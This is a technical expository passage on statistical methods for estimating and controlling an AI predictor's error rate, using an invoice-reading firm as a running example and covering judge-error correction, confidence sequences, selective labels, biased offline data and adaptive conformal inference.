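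A single failure can add thousands of uses to the testing that a reliability claim requires. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, ask how many times a safety program must work before an assessor can assign a probability of about 99% to its next 46 uses all succeeding. With a uniform prior, the program needs 4,602 uses without failure, or 9,229 in total if one fails. They then keep only the probabilities that the uniform prior gives to three ranges of failure rates and assume the worst case within each range. The program now needs about 39,000 to 47,000 uses without failure, depending on where the ranges begin and end, or 52,000 to 63,000 with one failure. After a failure, this method can never support a failure rate below the start of the highest range. If that range starts above about 1 in 4,600,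 no number of later successes can support the 99% claim.

All these calculations assume that the checks are independent. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) drops that assumption and shows that a conservative assessor's confidence must eventually fall as clean runs accumulate without limit, because closely related tests would also produce a very long series of clean runs. For the invoice firm, a thousand clean readings of one supplier's standard form may provide little more evidence than one check.

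### When the checker makes mistakes

Checking by hand is slow, so many firms have a language model judge the outputs instead. The judge is fallible too. Its sensitivity s is the share of wrong readings that it flags, and its specificity c is the share of right readings that it clears. The apparent error rate p, the share of all readings that it flags, is then

p = sγ + (1 − c)(1 − γ).

The first term counts the errors it catches and the other counts its false alarms. Solving for γ gives

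γ = (p + c − 1)/(s + c − 1).

Suppose the judge flags 12% of readings, with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95. The corrected rate is (0.12 − 0.05)/0.75, or about 9.3%. A firm that used the uncorrected 12% would ignore the predictor, but the corrected rate is just low enough to justify following it.

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models and shows that the uncorrected rate can be too high or too low. With this judge, it is too high when the true rate is below 20% and too low when the true rate is above 20%. A predictor with a true error rate of 2% appears to have a rate of 6.5%, and one with a true rate of 30% appears to have 27.5%, so good and bad predictors look more alike than they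 are.

The correction divides by s + c − 1, which is zero for a judge that guesses at random. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) therefore lists better-than-random judging as an assumption. When s + c is close to 1, sampling errors are greatly magnified. If s + c were 1.05, an error of one percentage point in p would move the estimate by 20 points. The formula can also give a negative rate, for instance if this judge flags fewer than 5% of readings. Lee and colleagues report zero in that case.

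#### How uncertain is the corrected rate?

The firm has to estimate s and c as well, from readings that both a person and the judge have checked. Lee and colleagues include this uncertainty in the margin of error. Leaving out small-sample adjustments, the standard error is

√[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − γ)²c(1 − c)/m₀ + γ²s(1 − s)/m₁] / (s + c − 1),

where n is the number of readings that only the judge has seen, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of right and wrong readings that a person has checked. (*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the estimator's distribution in large samples.)

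A large n shrinks only the first term. If the firm checks 200 random readings by hand and finds about 181 right and 19 wrong, the 95% margin is about ±4.5 percentage points, even with an unlimited number of other readings scored by the judge. Most of that margin comes from uncertainty in the specificity, because right readings are so common that a small change in the false-alarm rate shifts the estimate a lot.

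Lee and colleagues suggest starting with about 10 hand-checked examples each of right and wrong answers, then adding more of whichever kind contributes most to the margin of error. The best split of 200 checks here would be about 168 right readings and 32 wrong ones, for a margin of ±4.3 points. Using the 200 random checks directly, without the judge, gives ±4.0 points, so the correction is worse than not using the judge, given this judge and this error rate. Lee and colleagues map out where the correction beats human checking alone, which depends on s, c and the true rate.

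### Correcting many AI labels with a few checks

The firm can get more out of the same judge by combining its flags with the hand checks. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced a general method for this, prediction-powered inference, in the journal *Science* in 2023. For an error rate it works as follows:

1. Take the share of readings that the judge flags in the large sample, here 12%.
2. In the hand-checked sample, find the share of wrong readings and subtract the share that the judge flags. On average this judge misses errors in 1.9% of readings and raises false alarms in 4.5%, so the difference is −2.7 points.
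3. Add the two numbers. The estimate is again 9.3%.

The firm doesn't need to know how accurate the judge is, because any tendency to flag too many or too few readings also appears in the hand-checked sample, and the subtraction removes it. But a bad judge still adds noise. If the judge's flags were decided by coin tosses, the estimate would be right on average, but its margin would be ±8.0 points, twice the margin from the hand checks alone.

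*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* describes a refined estimator that prevents this by replacing each flag with the probability that a flagged reading is wrong, as estimated from the hand checks. Here about 62% of flagged readings and 2% of cleared ones are wrong. If the judge flagged readings at random, these two percentages would be about the same, and its flags would hardly affect the result.

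| Method, with 200 hand checks and many judged readings | 95% margin in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen correction | ±4.5 |
| Hand checks alone | ±4.0 |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±3.5 |
| Refined estimator | ±3.0 |

With the refined estimator, 200 human checks combined with the judge give as precise an estimate of the error rate as 364 human checks alone. The judge usefully reduces the number of human checks needed but does not come close to replacing them.

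The ranking can reverse if the hand-checked readings come from a different batch. Suppose the firm reuses checks from an old batch in which 30% of readings were wrong, and the judge's sensitivity and specificity have not changed. The Rogan–Gladen correction still gives 9.3% for the new batch. Prediction-powered inference gives 14.5%, because the old batch had a different balance of misses and false alarms, and the refined estimator gives 17.8%. Lee and colleagues prefer the Rogan–Gladen correction for this reason, but their argument depends on the judge being equally good in both batches. If the new scans are harder to read, the judge may miss more errors, which would make all three estimates wrong. A firm that can draw its hand checks at random from the current batch avoids the problem and can use the more precise method.

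### Estimating without any right answers

Sometimes nobody can check anything, or not soon enough. The firm may still be able to learn from how often different predictors agree. Suppose two predictors answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether an invoice includes sales tax. If both have error rate e and their mistakes are independent, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = (1 − e)² + e².

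If they agree 82% of the time, e(1 − e) is 0.09, and e is 10%. (It could also be 90%, so the firm has to assume that the predictors beat a coin toss.)

Shared mistakes make this estimate too low. Suppose both predictors misread the same 10% of invoices, perhaps because of smudged scans, and err independently at a rate of 11.3% on the rest. They still agree on 82% of invoices, so the formula still gives an error rate of 10%. But each is wrong on about 20% of invoices, so the firm would follow a predictor with about twice the error rate it can tolerate.

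Disagreement between two predictors is more reliable evidence about their error rates than agreement. When they give different answers to a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is wrong. If they disagree 18% of the time, their error rates add up to at least 18%, so the average is at least 9% whether or not their mistakes are independent. The disagreement rate doesn't give a useful upper limit, because both could be wrong every time they agree.

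With three predictors, the firm can drop the assumption that they are equally good. If each errs equally often on "yes" and "no" cases and their mistakes are independent, then for any two of them

2 × agreement − 1 = (1 − 2e₁)(1 − 2e₂).

Suppose A and B agree 86% of the time, A and C 77%, and B and C 74%. Doubling each rate and subtracting 1 gives 0.72, 0.54 and 0.48. Multiplying the two values that involve A and dividing by the third gives (1 − 2e)² = 0.81, where e is A's error rate, so e is 5%. The same steps give 10% for B and 20% for C.

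In 1979, Dawid and Skene published a more general method, developed for medical records in which several clinicians might record different answers for the same patient. It allows more than two possible answers and different error rates for each. It starts with a provisional answer for each case, such as the majority answer, and estimates how often each source confuses one answer with another. It then uses those error rates to recalculate the probability that each possible answer is true, giving more weight to the better sources, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing much. This method too assumes that the sources err independently once the true answer is fixed. Three versions of the same language model could make the same mistakes, and their agreement would then lead the method to overestimate their accuracy.

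#### Letting the model imagine more data

The posterior hallucination rate, from Jesson and colleagues, needs only one model and no further right answers beyond the examples in the prompt. Suppose a prompt contains a few labeled news snippets and then a new one to label. Their method runs in four steps:

1. The model continues the prompt by inventing more snippets and labels of the same kind.
2. The method uses this longer prompt to find which answers to the original question the model now considers unlikely.
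3. The model answers the question again from the original, shorter prompt, and the method counts how many of these answers are among the unlikely ones.
4. It repeats this with other invented continuations and takes the average.

If the examples make the task clear to the model, its answers fit the data it invents. If they don't, each invented continuation may imply a different task, and many answers will look unlikely. This rests on a theorem by Joseph Doob, which implies that the process behind a series of observations can be identified if the series is long enough. Inventing a long series is therefore equivalent to drawing one possible process at random.

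The method is valid only under two strong assumptions: the order of the examples doesn't matter, and the model's predictions match those of a Bayesian who knows how such tasks are distributed. Jesson and colleagues first tested it on artificial regression problems, where they could calculate the true hallucination rate. The estimates were close but tended to be too low, especially with many examples. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they can lead a decision maker to trust the model too much.

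They also tested the estimate on six language tasks with Llama-2-7B, a small model from 2023. The estimate followed the actual error rate closely for sentiment, subjectivity and news topics. It did not for medical question pairs and two tests of logical implication, where the model did little better than guessing. To match the error rates, they also had to raise the cutoff for counting an answer as unlikely from the 5% they used for hallucinations to 75%. A user who doesn't have the right answers cannot easily tell whether the model is good enough at a task for the estimate to work. Checking a few dozen answers would show this, and would also give a direct estimate of the error rate.

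#### Is checking easier than solving?

Bastounis, Campodonico and colleagues (2024), in *On the consistent reasoning paradox of intelligence and optimal trust in AI*, argue that recognizing a right answer can be strictly harder than finding one. It is often easier, which is why using a second model as a checker seems promising. In one of their examples, the task is to deliver a total dose of 1 in the shortest time using two chemotherapy treatments, each with its own dose rate. The answer is to use only the faster treatment, but if the rates are equal, any division between the two is right.

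The difficulty is that the question can state the same rate in endlessly many ways, including as a computer program that produces better and better approximations of it. Bastounis and colleagues state that some AI can answer every problem of this kind correctly if each comes in one fixed wording. But an AI that always answers, whatever the wording, must be wrong infinitely often. No checker can reliably detect these errors, even with access to a true solution, because a different answer may also be right. For example, a checker given 7 as a correct answer to "name a prime number" cannot reject 11 just because it differs. Even a randomized checker cannot be right with a probability above 50% on every input.

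The result rules out a checker that works on every possible input, but a firm can still measure an average error rate. An invoice has one amount due, which a person can read. Where several answers can be right, a judge that compares each output with a single reference answer will flag some correct outputs as wrong, and the firm has to count these false alarms when it estimates the judge's specificity. Bastounis and colleagues also show that a system allowed to say "I don't know" can avoid wrong answers altogether. In their example, given enough time, it has to decline only when the dose rates are equal.

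### Looking at the results again and again

The 95% bound from 29 clean checks is valid if the firm decides in advance to check 29 readings. In practice, people look at the results as they come in and stop when the results are favorable. Suppose the firm stops after 29 checks if there are no errors, and otherwise continues to 46, 61 and 76, applying the limit from the table above each time. Each test alone would pass a predictor with a 10% error rate at most 5% of the time, but the four together pass it about 10% of the time. If the firm kept checking until the predictor passed, it would eventually pass for certain, because random fluctuations would at some point bring its error count within the limit.

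A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one after each check, that all contain the true rate at the same time with a probability of 95%. The easiest way to understand it is as a bet. The firm starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets against the claim that the error rate is 10% or more:

- After each right reading, it multiplies the stake by 0.98/0.90, or about 1.089.
- After each wrong reading, it multiplies the stake by 0.02/0.10, or 0.2.

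If the true rate is 10%, the stake stays the same on average, since 0.9 × 1.089 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 1. If the rate is higher, the stake shrinks on average. In either case, by Ville's inequality, such a stake has at most a 1-in-20 chance of ever reaching 20. The firm can therefore check the stake after every reading and start following the predictor as soon as the stake reaches 20, and it will accept a bad predictor at most 5% of the time.

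This takes 36 checks instead of 29 if none finds an error, and each error adds about 19 more. In return, a predictor with a 2% error rate always passes eventually, after about 60 checks on average, whereas the single test of 29 checks rejects it 44% of the time.

To get a full confidence sequence, the firm places a similar bet against every possible error rate and keeps the rates for which the stake has never reached 20. If it has no specific alternative such as the 2%, it can spread each bet evenly over all rates. The upper bound then falls below 10% after 69 checks that find no errors.

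#### When the rate changes

A confidence sequence allows for repeated looks, but it is slow to show that a predictor has become worse. Suppose the firm has found 4 errors in 200 checks when the error rate jumps to 30%. The overall share of errors will take about 80 more checks to reach 10%. If the firm looks only at the latest 30 checks, the share reaches 10% after about 9. But the shorter record is noisier. Even at a steady 2% error rate, about one window in 45 would contain three or more errors, or at least 10%, so the firm would get some false alarms.

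A software update changes the system on a known date, and the firm may be fairly sure that the new version is no worse. Zhao and colleagues calculate how much the old version's record counts in that case. For the self-driving cars that needed 69 million clean miles, an updated car needs another 19 million if the assessor is 99% confident that it is at least as safe. If that confidence is 80%, it needs about 170 million, more than the original car did. The old car's record cannot remove a 20% doubt about the update, so the new version has to be driven to remove it.

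### When the data contain an unknown share of errors

Some decision makers care less about the error rate than about a quantity they want to estimate from the predictions, such as the average value of a customer. If a share ε of the data is hallucinated, not knowing ε doesn't make that average much harder to estimate. The median, for example, can be computed without ε and is still about as accurate as any estimate can be. But not knowing ε does make it harder to give a margin of error.

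Luo and Gao (2024), in *Adaptive Robust Confidence Intervals*, study normally distributed data with a standard deviation of 1, in which up to 5% of the values may be arbitrary. If ε is known, the shortest possible interval has a length of order 1/√n + ε. If it is unknown, the length is of order

1/√(log n) + 1/√(log(1/ε)).

This applies even if every value is correct, because the interval must also be valid for contaminated data, and a contaminated sample can look exactly like a clean one with a different average.

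Luo and Gao construct an interval of this length from the tails of the data. Bad values can add points to the lower tail, but they can't remove the good points already there, so a low percentile may be much too low but can't be much too high. It therefore gives a safe lower limit for the average, and the upper tail gives an upper limit in the same way. Normal data have few values in the tails, so the limits improve very slowly as the sample grows. With 10,000 clean values, a statistician who knows they are clean gets an interval 0.04 standard deviations wide, while Luo and Gao's formula gives about 1.24. With a million values, the widths are 0.004 and about 0.90.

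*Adaptive Robust Confidence Sets in High Dimensions* (Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues, 2026) finds a similar penalty when the average has many components. It also shows that a broad class of algorithms would need an impractical amount of computation to reach the smallest possible confidence region. Fast algorithms can compute the estimate alone, without a margin of error, even when ε is unknown.

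The result is worse for yes-or-no data. In *Robust Confidence Intervals for a Binomial Proportion*, Cho, Luo and Gao (2025) consider a sample with 90% zeros and 10% ones. The true rate could be 10% with clean data, or zero with 10% bad data. No sample size can distinguish the two, so a valid interval is always at least 0.1 wide. The invoice firm has the same problem if it never tests its judge against a person and the judge marks an unknown share of readings arbitrarily. If the judge then flags 10% of readings, the true error rate could be 10% or zero.

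A record with no flags is much more informative. Cho and colleagues show that if fewer than half the marks are arbitrary, the error rate after n clean marks is below 4 ln(2/α)/n with probability 1 − α. By this formula, the firm would need 148 clean marks to be 95% confident that the rate is below 10%. A direct calculation for the worst case lowers this to 59, about twice the 29 the firm would need if the checker were always right.

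## Theory of learning the error rate while deciding

So far the firm has learned the error rate by setting readings aside and checking them. It can also learn from the results of its decisions, but then each decision affects both the payoff on the current invoice and what the firm knows when the next one arrives.

For the firm that gives even odds to error rates of 2% and 30%, each correct reading multiplies the odds in favor of the 2% rate by 0.98/0.70, or 1.4. A wrong reading divides those odds by 0.30/0.02, or 15, so one error cancels about eight correct readings. After three correct readings in a row, the odds are 2.74 to 1 in favor of the 2% rate, and the mean error rate is 9.5%, just below the break-even threshold of 10%.

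But suppose feedback comes only from complaints about readings the firm followed. Following the first reading is worth −6, so a firm that considers only the immediate payoff ignores it and learns nothing. Following the next reading is therefore also worth −6, and the firm never follows any.

### Paying to find out

A firm that looks further ahead could follow the predictor until its first error and then stop for good. At error rate γ it follows the first reading for certain, the second with probability 1 − γ, the third with probability (1 − γ)², and so on. With n invoices to come, the expected number followed is

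(1 − (1 − γ)^n)/γ,

and each is worth 8 minutes at a 2% rate or −20 at a 30% rate.

| Invoices to come | Expected total at 2% | Expected total at 30% | Average at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +8.0 | −20.0 | −6.0 |
| 3 | +23.5 | −43.8 | −10.1 |
| 8 | +59.7 | −62.8 | −1.6 |
| 9 | +66.5 | −64.0 | +1.3 |
| 50 | +254 | −67 | +94 |
| 1,000 | +400 | −67 | +167 |

The policy pays from nine invoices onward. With eight or fewer, no other plan beats ignoring the predictor either.

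Stopping at the first error is too strict for a long run, because even the good predictor makes an error every 50 invoices on average. A firm with 1,000 invoices could instead quit only if it sees a fourth error within the first 30, and otherwise follow the predictor on all the rest. It would gain about 3,765 minutes on average, compared with 167 if it stopped at the first error and 4,000 if it knew the error rate from the start.

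*Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (Wei, 2020) solves this kind of problem for a decision maker whose initial beliefs about the success rate follow a Beta distribution. Accepting a case earns 1 − c if it succeeds and −c if it fails, while rejecting it earns 0 and reveals nothing. With c = 0.9, these are the invoice payoffs divided by 100. If later rewards count less than earlier ones, the best policy is to accept cases until the success rate so far falls below a threshold, then stop permanently. The threshold starts low and rises toward c as cases accumulate, so a success rate of 85% might justify continuing after a few cases but not after several hundred.

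Whether to start following the AI depends on how much future cases matter. In the 2%-or-30% example, if each invoice matters d times as much as the one before it, following the AI until its first error is worthwhile when d is above 6/7. Wei also considers a decision maker who cares only about the average result over an endless future. Any finite loss from learning then has no effect on the average, and the best policies keep accepting some cases however bad the record looks.

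### Learning without a prior

The 30-invoice trial works well because the firm designed it for those two error rates. If the predictor did well on the first 30 invoices and then failed, the firm would go on following it. The exponential-weights algorithm needs neither a prior nor a constant error rate. Here it runs over two options, "follow the AI" and "use the fallback":

1. Give each option a weight of 1.
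2. Choose an option at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights.
3. After the feedback, multiply each option's weight by e^(−η × loss), where η is a small positive number.

Losses have to lie between 0 and 1. For the invoice firm, one unit of loss can stand for 100 minutes, so following a right reading counts as 0, typing the amount as 0.1, and following a wrong reading as 1.

The guarantee comes from tracking the total weight. With T decisions and N options, the total cannot fall below the final weight of the best option, which is e^(−η × its total loss). Each round also shrinks the total by a factor of at most e^(−η × expected loss + η²/8), by a standard inequality called Hoeffding's lemma. Comparing the two gives

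regret ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8.

The right-hand side is smallest at η = √(8 ln N/T), where it equals √((T/2) ln N). For T = 1,000 and N = 2, this is about 18.6, or 1,860 minutes, which is under 2 minutes per invoice. If the predictor's rate stays at either 2% or 30% throughout, the actual regret is about 950 minutes.

With these losses, one error lowers the weight of following as much as nine correct readings raise it. The algorithm therefore favors following exactly when the observed share of errors is below 10%, even though it has no programmed threshold. It adjusts slowly, and after 30 correct readings in a row it still follows with a probability of only 56%.

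The bound compares the firm with the better of two fixed policies, always following the predictor and always typing. If the predictor is excellent on one supplier's invoices and terrible on another's, both policies may do poorly, and so may the algorithm. The bound holds only on average over the algorithm's random choices, so a particular run can do worse. It is also weak for short runs. With fewer than about 35 invoices, a firm that always ignores the predictor has a smaller guaranteed regret than one that uses the algorithm.

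The algorithm in this form also needs to know what each option would have earned, including whether an ignored reading was right.

### When only some outcomes are visible

Computer scientists call one-sided feedback "apple tasting", after a sorter who learns an apple's quality only by biting into it. *Apple Tasting* (2023) studies a version in which the learner sees the true label only after predicting 1. The learner therefore soon finds out if it has trusted a bad predictor, but not if it has distrusted a good one.

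One-sided feedback also distorts the record. Suppose a firm follows each of many predictors until its first error, then calculates the share of that predictor's observed predictions that were wrong. For predictors with a true error rate of 2%, these shares average 8%, because a few early errors produce very high shares and the firm never observes the later correct predictions that would lower them.

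The remedy is to keep following some predictions that look unattractive, or to check them by other means. *Apple Tasting Revisited* (2021) classes the problem as "easy", meaning that the best achievable regret grows in proportion to √T, as it does with full feedback. But it adds that a common kind of algorithm with this guarantee tends to be too cautious in practice and is competitive only when T is very large. *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (2026) lets the learner choose the order of the cases, as a firm with a stack of invoices could.

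For the invoice firm, checking is the faster way to explore. Following a reading from the 30% predictor takes up 20 minutes on average, whereas comparing an ignored reading with the clerk's amount takes seconds.

#### Labels that depend on earlier decisions

Someone else's past decisions often determine which outcomes are on record. A bank knows whether a borrower repaid only if it made the loan. *Hiring as Exploration*, a 2024 paper on résumé screening, has the same difficulty with its archival data. If an algorithm selects an applicant whom the firm never interviewed, there is no interview outcome to judge the choice by.

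Suppose half of the scans are clean and half are smudged, and the predictor misreads 2% of the clean ones and 30% of the smudged ones. If the clerks have followed only its readings of clean scans, the record shows an error rate of 2%, although the overall rate is 16%. Reweighting the recorded cases doesn't help, because none of them resembles a smudged scan. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) argues that standard corrections for selection often fail in this situation, even if the data include everything the experts saw.

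They propose using the experts' consistency to fill in the missing labels. For example, if every clerk rejects readings from a certain scanner, the firm could count those readings as wrong. This works only if the clerks are right. If they all share a prejudice, the firm would record it as fact. It is safer to follow or check a random share of the cases that people would normally reject. Wei cites work by Kilbertus and colleagues showing that a fixed cutoff can prevent later policies from ever reaching the best one, while a policy that sometimes accepts at random lets the learner find it.

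#### Paid checks

When checks cost money, people tend to check the outputs that already look suspicious. Ao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence*, study a manager who compares chatbots or other service systems using cheap AI scores and some expensive human audits. They prove that if the manager is more likely to audit suspicious cases, simply averaging the audited outcomes can give a wrong answer, even with unlimited audits.

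For example, out of 1,000 readings, the fallible judge from the section on estimation flags 120, of which about 75 are wrong, and clears 880, of which about 19 are wrong. If the firm audits all the flagged readings and a random 5% of the cleared ones, about 46% of the audited readings are wrong, although the true error rate is 9.3%.

Ao and colleagues correct for this by dividing the difference between the human's and the AI's verdicts in each audited case by that case's probability of being audited. Each missed error the firm finds among the cleared readings then counts 20 times, and the estimate averages 9.3%. The firm has to know the audit probability for every case, and that probability has to be above zero.

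The estimate is noisy because finding one more missed error raises it by two percentage points. Ao and colleagues audit most where the AI score is least reliable, using Jerzy Neyman's 1934 rule. In this example, the rule means auditing flagged readings about four times as often as cleared ones, instead of 20 times. With the same 164 audits, the 95% margin shrinks from ±4.1 to ±3.2 points. In Ao and colleagues' simulations, this allocation cut total costs by about half compared with auditing every case at the same rate.

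*Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) recommends a similar plan for researchers who use AI to label records as treated or untreated. They would read all the records that the AI marks as treated or ambiguous, all those that conflict with another data field, and a random sample of the rest. Checking only the flagged records, a common practice, cannot reveal which treated records the AI missed. The random sample may have to be large. In one of the paper's test cases, a pilot of 400 records contained only four misses, too few for the method to give a verdict.

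#### Delay

Complaints about the invoices arrive weeks later, so a firm that counts a reading as correct until someone complains will underestimate its predictor's error rate. Suppose the firm acts on 100 readings a week, 30% of them are wrong, and each error leads to a complaint four weeks later. After eight weeks, the firm has heard only about errors in the first four weeks' invoices, so its recorded error rate is 15%.

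Leaving recent cases out until their results are due corrects the bias. Ao and colleagues prove that their guarantees still hold if the calculation uses only audits that have come back. In their problem, delay postpones the final choice by at most the longest wait and costs no extra money. But the invoice firm has to keep processing invoices while it waits, so delay can increase its losses. At even odds, it loses an expected 2,400 minutes if it follows all 400 readings from the first four weeks. If it instead follows ten readings and types the rest until complaints have had time to arrive, the expected loss from learning is 60 minutes.

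### Records from somewhere else

A firm may have no results of its own but have a large record of another firm's results. If that record applied to its own invoices, the firm could skip the expensive early learning, but it may not know how much the two firms' invoices differ.

Cheung and Lyu (2024), in *Leveraging (Biased) Information*, ask whether an algorithm can benefit from such a record when it is accurate and still do no worse than usual when the record is misleading. They study bandit problems, in which a learner repeatedly picks one of several options and sees only that option's result. They use UCB as the baseline, a common algorithm that picks the option with the highest plausible value, which is its average result so far plus a margin that shrinks as results accumulate.

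Without some limit on the bias in the old data, no algorithm can have substantially lower regret than UCB when the data are accurate and also do no worse than UCB when they aren't. In the proof, the old data favor option 1, and an algorithm that uses them to lower its regret substantially has to pick option 2 very rarely. If option 2 has since become slightly better than option 1, the algorithm still has exactly the same old data and sees too few new results from option 2 to notice the change, so its regret is worse than UCB's. Even an unlimited amount of old data doesn't help, because the uncertainty is about whether the data still apply.

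An error rate of 12% over a million readings elsewhere would give the invoice firm reason to ignore the predictor. If the firm does so and stops checking the predictor's accuracy, it will never find out that the error rate on its own invoices is 2%.

A known limit on the bias removes the problem. For each option, Cheung and Lyu's algorithm, MIN-UCB, calculates one plausible maximum from new results alone and another from old and new results together, with an allowance for bias, and uses the smaller. If the invoice firm is sure that its own rate is within 1.5 percentage points of the recorded 12%, the rate must be above 10%, and the firm can ignore the predictor without a trial. If the two rates could differ by 5 points, the firm can't decide from the record alone. Cheung and Lyu point out that the algorithm can't learn this limit from new results as it runs, because that would contradict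 the impossibility proof.

*Best Arm Identification with Possibly Biased Offline Data* (Yang, Tan and Cheung, 2025) proves a similar impossibility for a learner who only wants to identify the best option. Both results concern guarantees, but a Bayesian with a sensible prior for the bias can still gain from old data on average. Cheung and Lyu's argument also depends on the learner seeing too few results from the neglected option, so it doesn't apply if the clerk's typing lets the firm check ignored readings for almost nothing.

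### Controlling errors instead of estimating them

Some methods become more cautious after each error and less cautious after each success, without estimating γ. A thermostat similarly keeps a room at 20 degrees without a model of the weather.

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, apply this to predictions that come as sets, such as "the amount is between 1,240 and 1,252". The user chooses a target α for the share of sets that miss the truth, say 10%. Ordinary conformal prediction makes each set just wide enough to have contained the truth in 90% of past cases, which works if new cases resemble old ones. Adaptive conformal inference replaces the fixed 10% with a level a that changes after every case:

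new a = a + h(α − e),

where e is 1 if the set missed the truth and 0 if it didn't, and h is a step size. A miss lowers a, which widens the next set.

The average miss rate over T cases then differs from α by at most

(max(a₁, 1 − a₁) + h)/(hT),

where a₁ is the starting level. This holds for any sequence of cases, even one that an adversary chose. The proof takes two steps. If a falls below 0, the set includes every possible answer, so it can't miss and a rises again. If a goes above 1, the set is empty, so it must miss and a falls. The level therefore stays between −h and 1 + h. But its total change is h times the sum of all the differences α − e, so that sum has to stay small too.

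With the step size of 0.005 that Gibbs and Candès used and a starting value of 10%, the limit is 181/T. The miss rate could therefore still be as high as 28% after 1,000 cases and about 12% after 10,000. A step size of 0.05 tightens the limit to 19/T but makes the sets swing between too wide and too narrow.

#### From sets to decisions

Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, adjust the decision directly. A number λ sets how boldly the system acts, and after each decision with a loss between 0 and 1 it changes by

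new λ = λ + h(ε − loss),

where ε is the average loss that the user accepts. The guarantee needs a setting λ_safe that brings the average loss down to ε or less within K steps, whatever happens. (A robot near pedestrians may need several steps to move out of the way.) The average loss after t steps is then at most

ε + ((λ₁ − λ_safe)/h + K)/t.

The invoice firm could follow readings whose stated confidence is above 1 − λ, and count a loss of 1 whenever it pays a wrong amount. At λ = 0 it follows no readings, so λ_safe is 0 and K is 1. With ε = 2%, h = 0.05 and λ starting at 0.10, it pays at most 23 wrong amounts in the first 1,000 invoices, even if the stated confidences are meaningless. Each wrong payment raises the required confidence by 4.9 points, and 49 invoices without a wrong payment lower it by the same amount.

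This rule also keeps the firm from ignoring the predictor forever. Ignoring a reading counts as a loss of 0, so λ rises while the firm types, and the firm eventually tries the predictor again, even if the predictor is bad. The guarantee therefore limits wrong payments but doesn't ensure that the predictor is worth using. If 30% of readings are wrong and all are marked 95%, the firm ends up following about one reading in 15 and loses 1.3 minutes per invoice compared with typing everything.

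#### Meeting the target without information

A firm that ignores every reading satisfies this guarantee. *Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* (Bhatnagar, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar loophole in the guarantee for sets. A system could answer "any amount" for nine invoices out of ten and give an empty set for the tenth. Its miss rate would be exactly 10%, but nobody would learn anything about any invoice. *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* (2026) includes such a method, the Trivial Predictor, as a baseline for checking coverage measures.

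The guarantee allows a method to alternate between full and empty sets because it covers only the long-run average. *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (2026) stresses that this average doesn't ensure reliable sets at any particular time. Bhatnagar and colleagues therefore also limit the regret on a loss that penalizes both misses and unnecessary width. Alternating between full and empty sets fails to limit that regret even on simple data.

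A strict long-run guarantee can do harm even without such tricks. Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, point out that even a perfectly calibrated system has lucky and unlucky runs. At a 10% miss rate, the number of misses in a million cases typically varies by about 300. Adaptive conformal inference with a step of 0.05 keeps that number within 19 of the target, so it has to offset good luck with prediction sets that are too narrow. Gui and colleagues prove that a guarantee needn't slow learning on stable data if its margin shrinks no faster than 1/√T, where T is the number of cases, but does slow it if the margin shrinks faster. They reach the best possible trade-off by using ordinary conformal prediction and overriding it only when the count of misses is about to leave the allowed range.

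### When the error rate changes

A Bayesian also reacts slowly to errors after a long good record. After 100 correct readings, a firm that believes the error rate is fixed at either 2% or 30% would need to see 13 errors in a row before it stopped following the readings.

Now suppose the firm thinks there is a 1% chance after each invoice that the predictor switches from one error rate to the other. The firm's confidence in the low rate can then never rise above 97%, however long the record. One error lowers that confidence to 65% and raises the mean error rate to 11.8%, so the firm ignores the next reading. If the firm checks one more reading against the clerk's amount and finds it right, the mean falls just below 10% and the firm starts following the predictor again. The firm will therefore stop following the predictor a few times when its error rate is still low.

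Allowing for possible switches gives old evidence less weight. Gibbs and Candès also tested a version of their update that explicitly discounts older misses, giving each one 95% of the weight of the next, for a memory of about 20 cases. The level a moved more smoothly but otherwise almost exactly as it did under the simple update, which already responds mainly to recent cases.

Methods that forget old cases require someone to choose how fast they forget. Bhatnagar and colleagues avoid this choice by starting a new learner at every step. Each learner is active for a limited time, short for most and long for a few, and the method combines the active learners by weighting them according to their recent success. Learners started after a sudden change are not influenced by older cases, so they soon get most of the weight. In any stretch of k cases the regret grows roughly like √k, and the method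 doesn't need to be told in advance when changes will occur. Such methods weaken the argument of Dallot and colleagues that probing a predictor is worthwhile only if its failure rate is constant.

Restarting doesn't help a firm that has stopped following readings and checks nothing, because it receives no new evidence. If the firm keeps following a random 1% of readings, it loses 0.2 minutes per invoice with the 30% predictor, but it will eventually notice an improvement.

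### Learning whether to trust the source

In the examples so far, the learner knows that the source may be wrong. *Bayesian Decision Making observing an Expert* (Jarne Ornia, Dyer and colleagues, 2025) considers a learner who doesn't. This learner sees the results an expert obtains, but not the expert's actions, and assumes that the expert always acts optimally. As data accumulate, the learner becomes certain of whichever possible world best explains those results. If the expert is only occasionally wrong, that is still the true world, but learning is slower. If the share of misleading results exceeds a certain level, a false world fits better, and more data make the learner "confidently wrong".

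Their remedy is to treat the expert's behavior as another unknown. The learner keeps joint beliefs about the world and about how often the expert takes each action. At each step it learns from either the expert or its own experience, whichever it expects to reveal more about the best action. Updating these beliefs exactly is generally impossible, so the learner has to approximate. The method assumes that the expert's behavior doesn't change and that the expert can't invent results. A hallucinating predictor violates the second assumption, because its outputs need not come from any real case.

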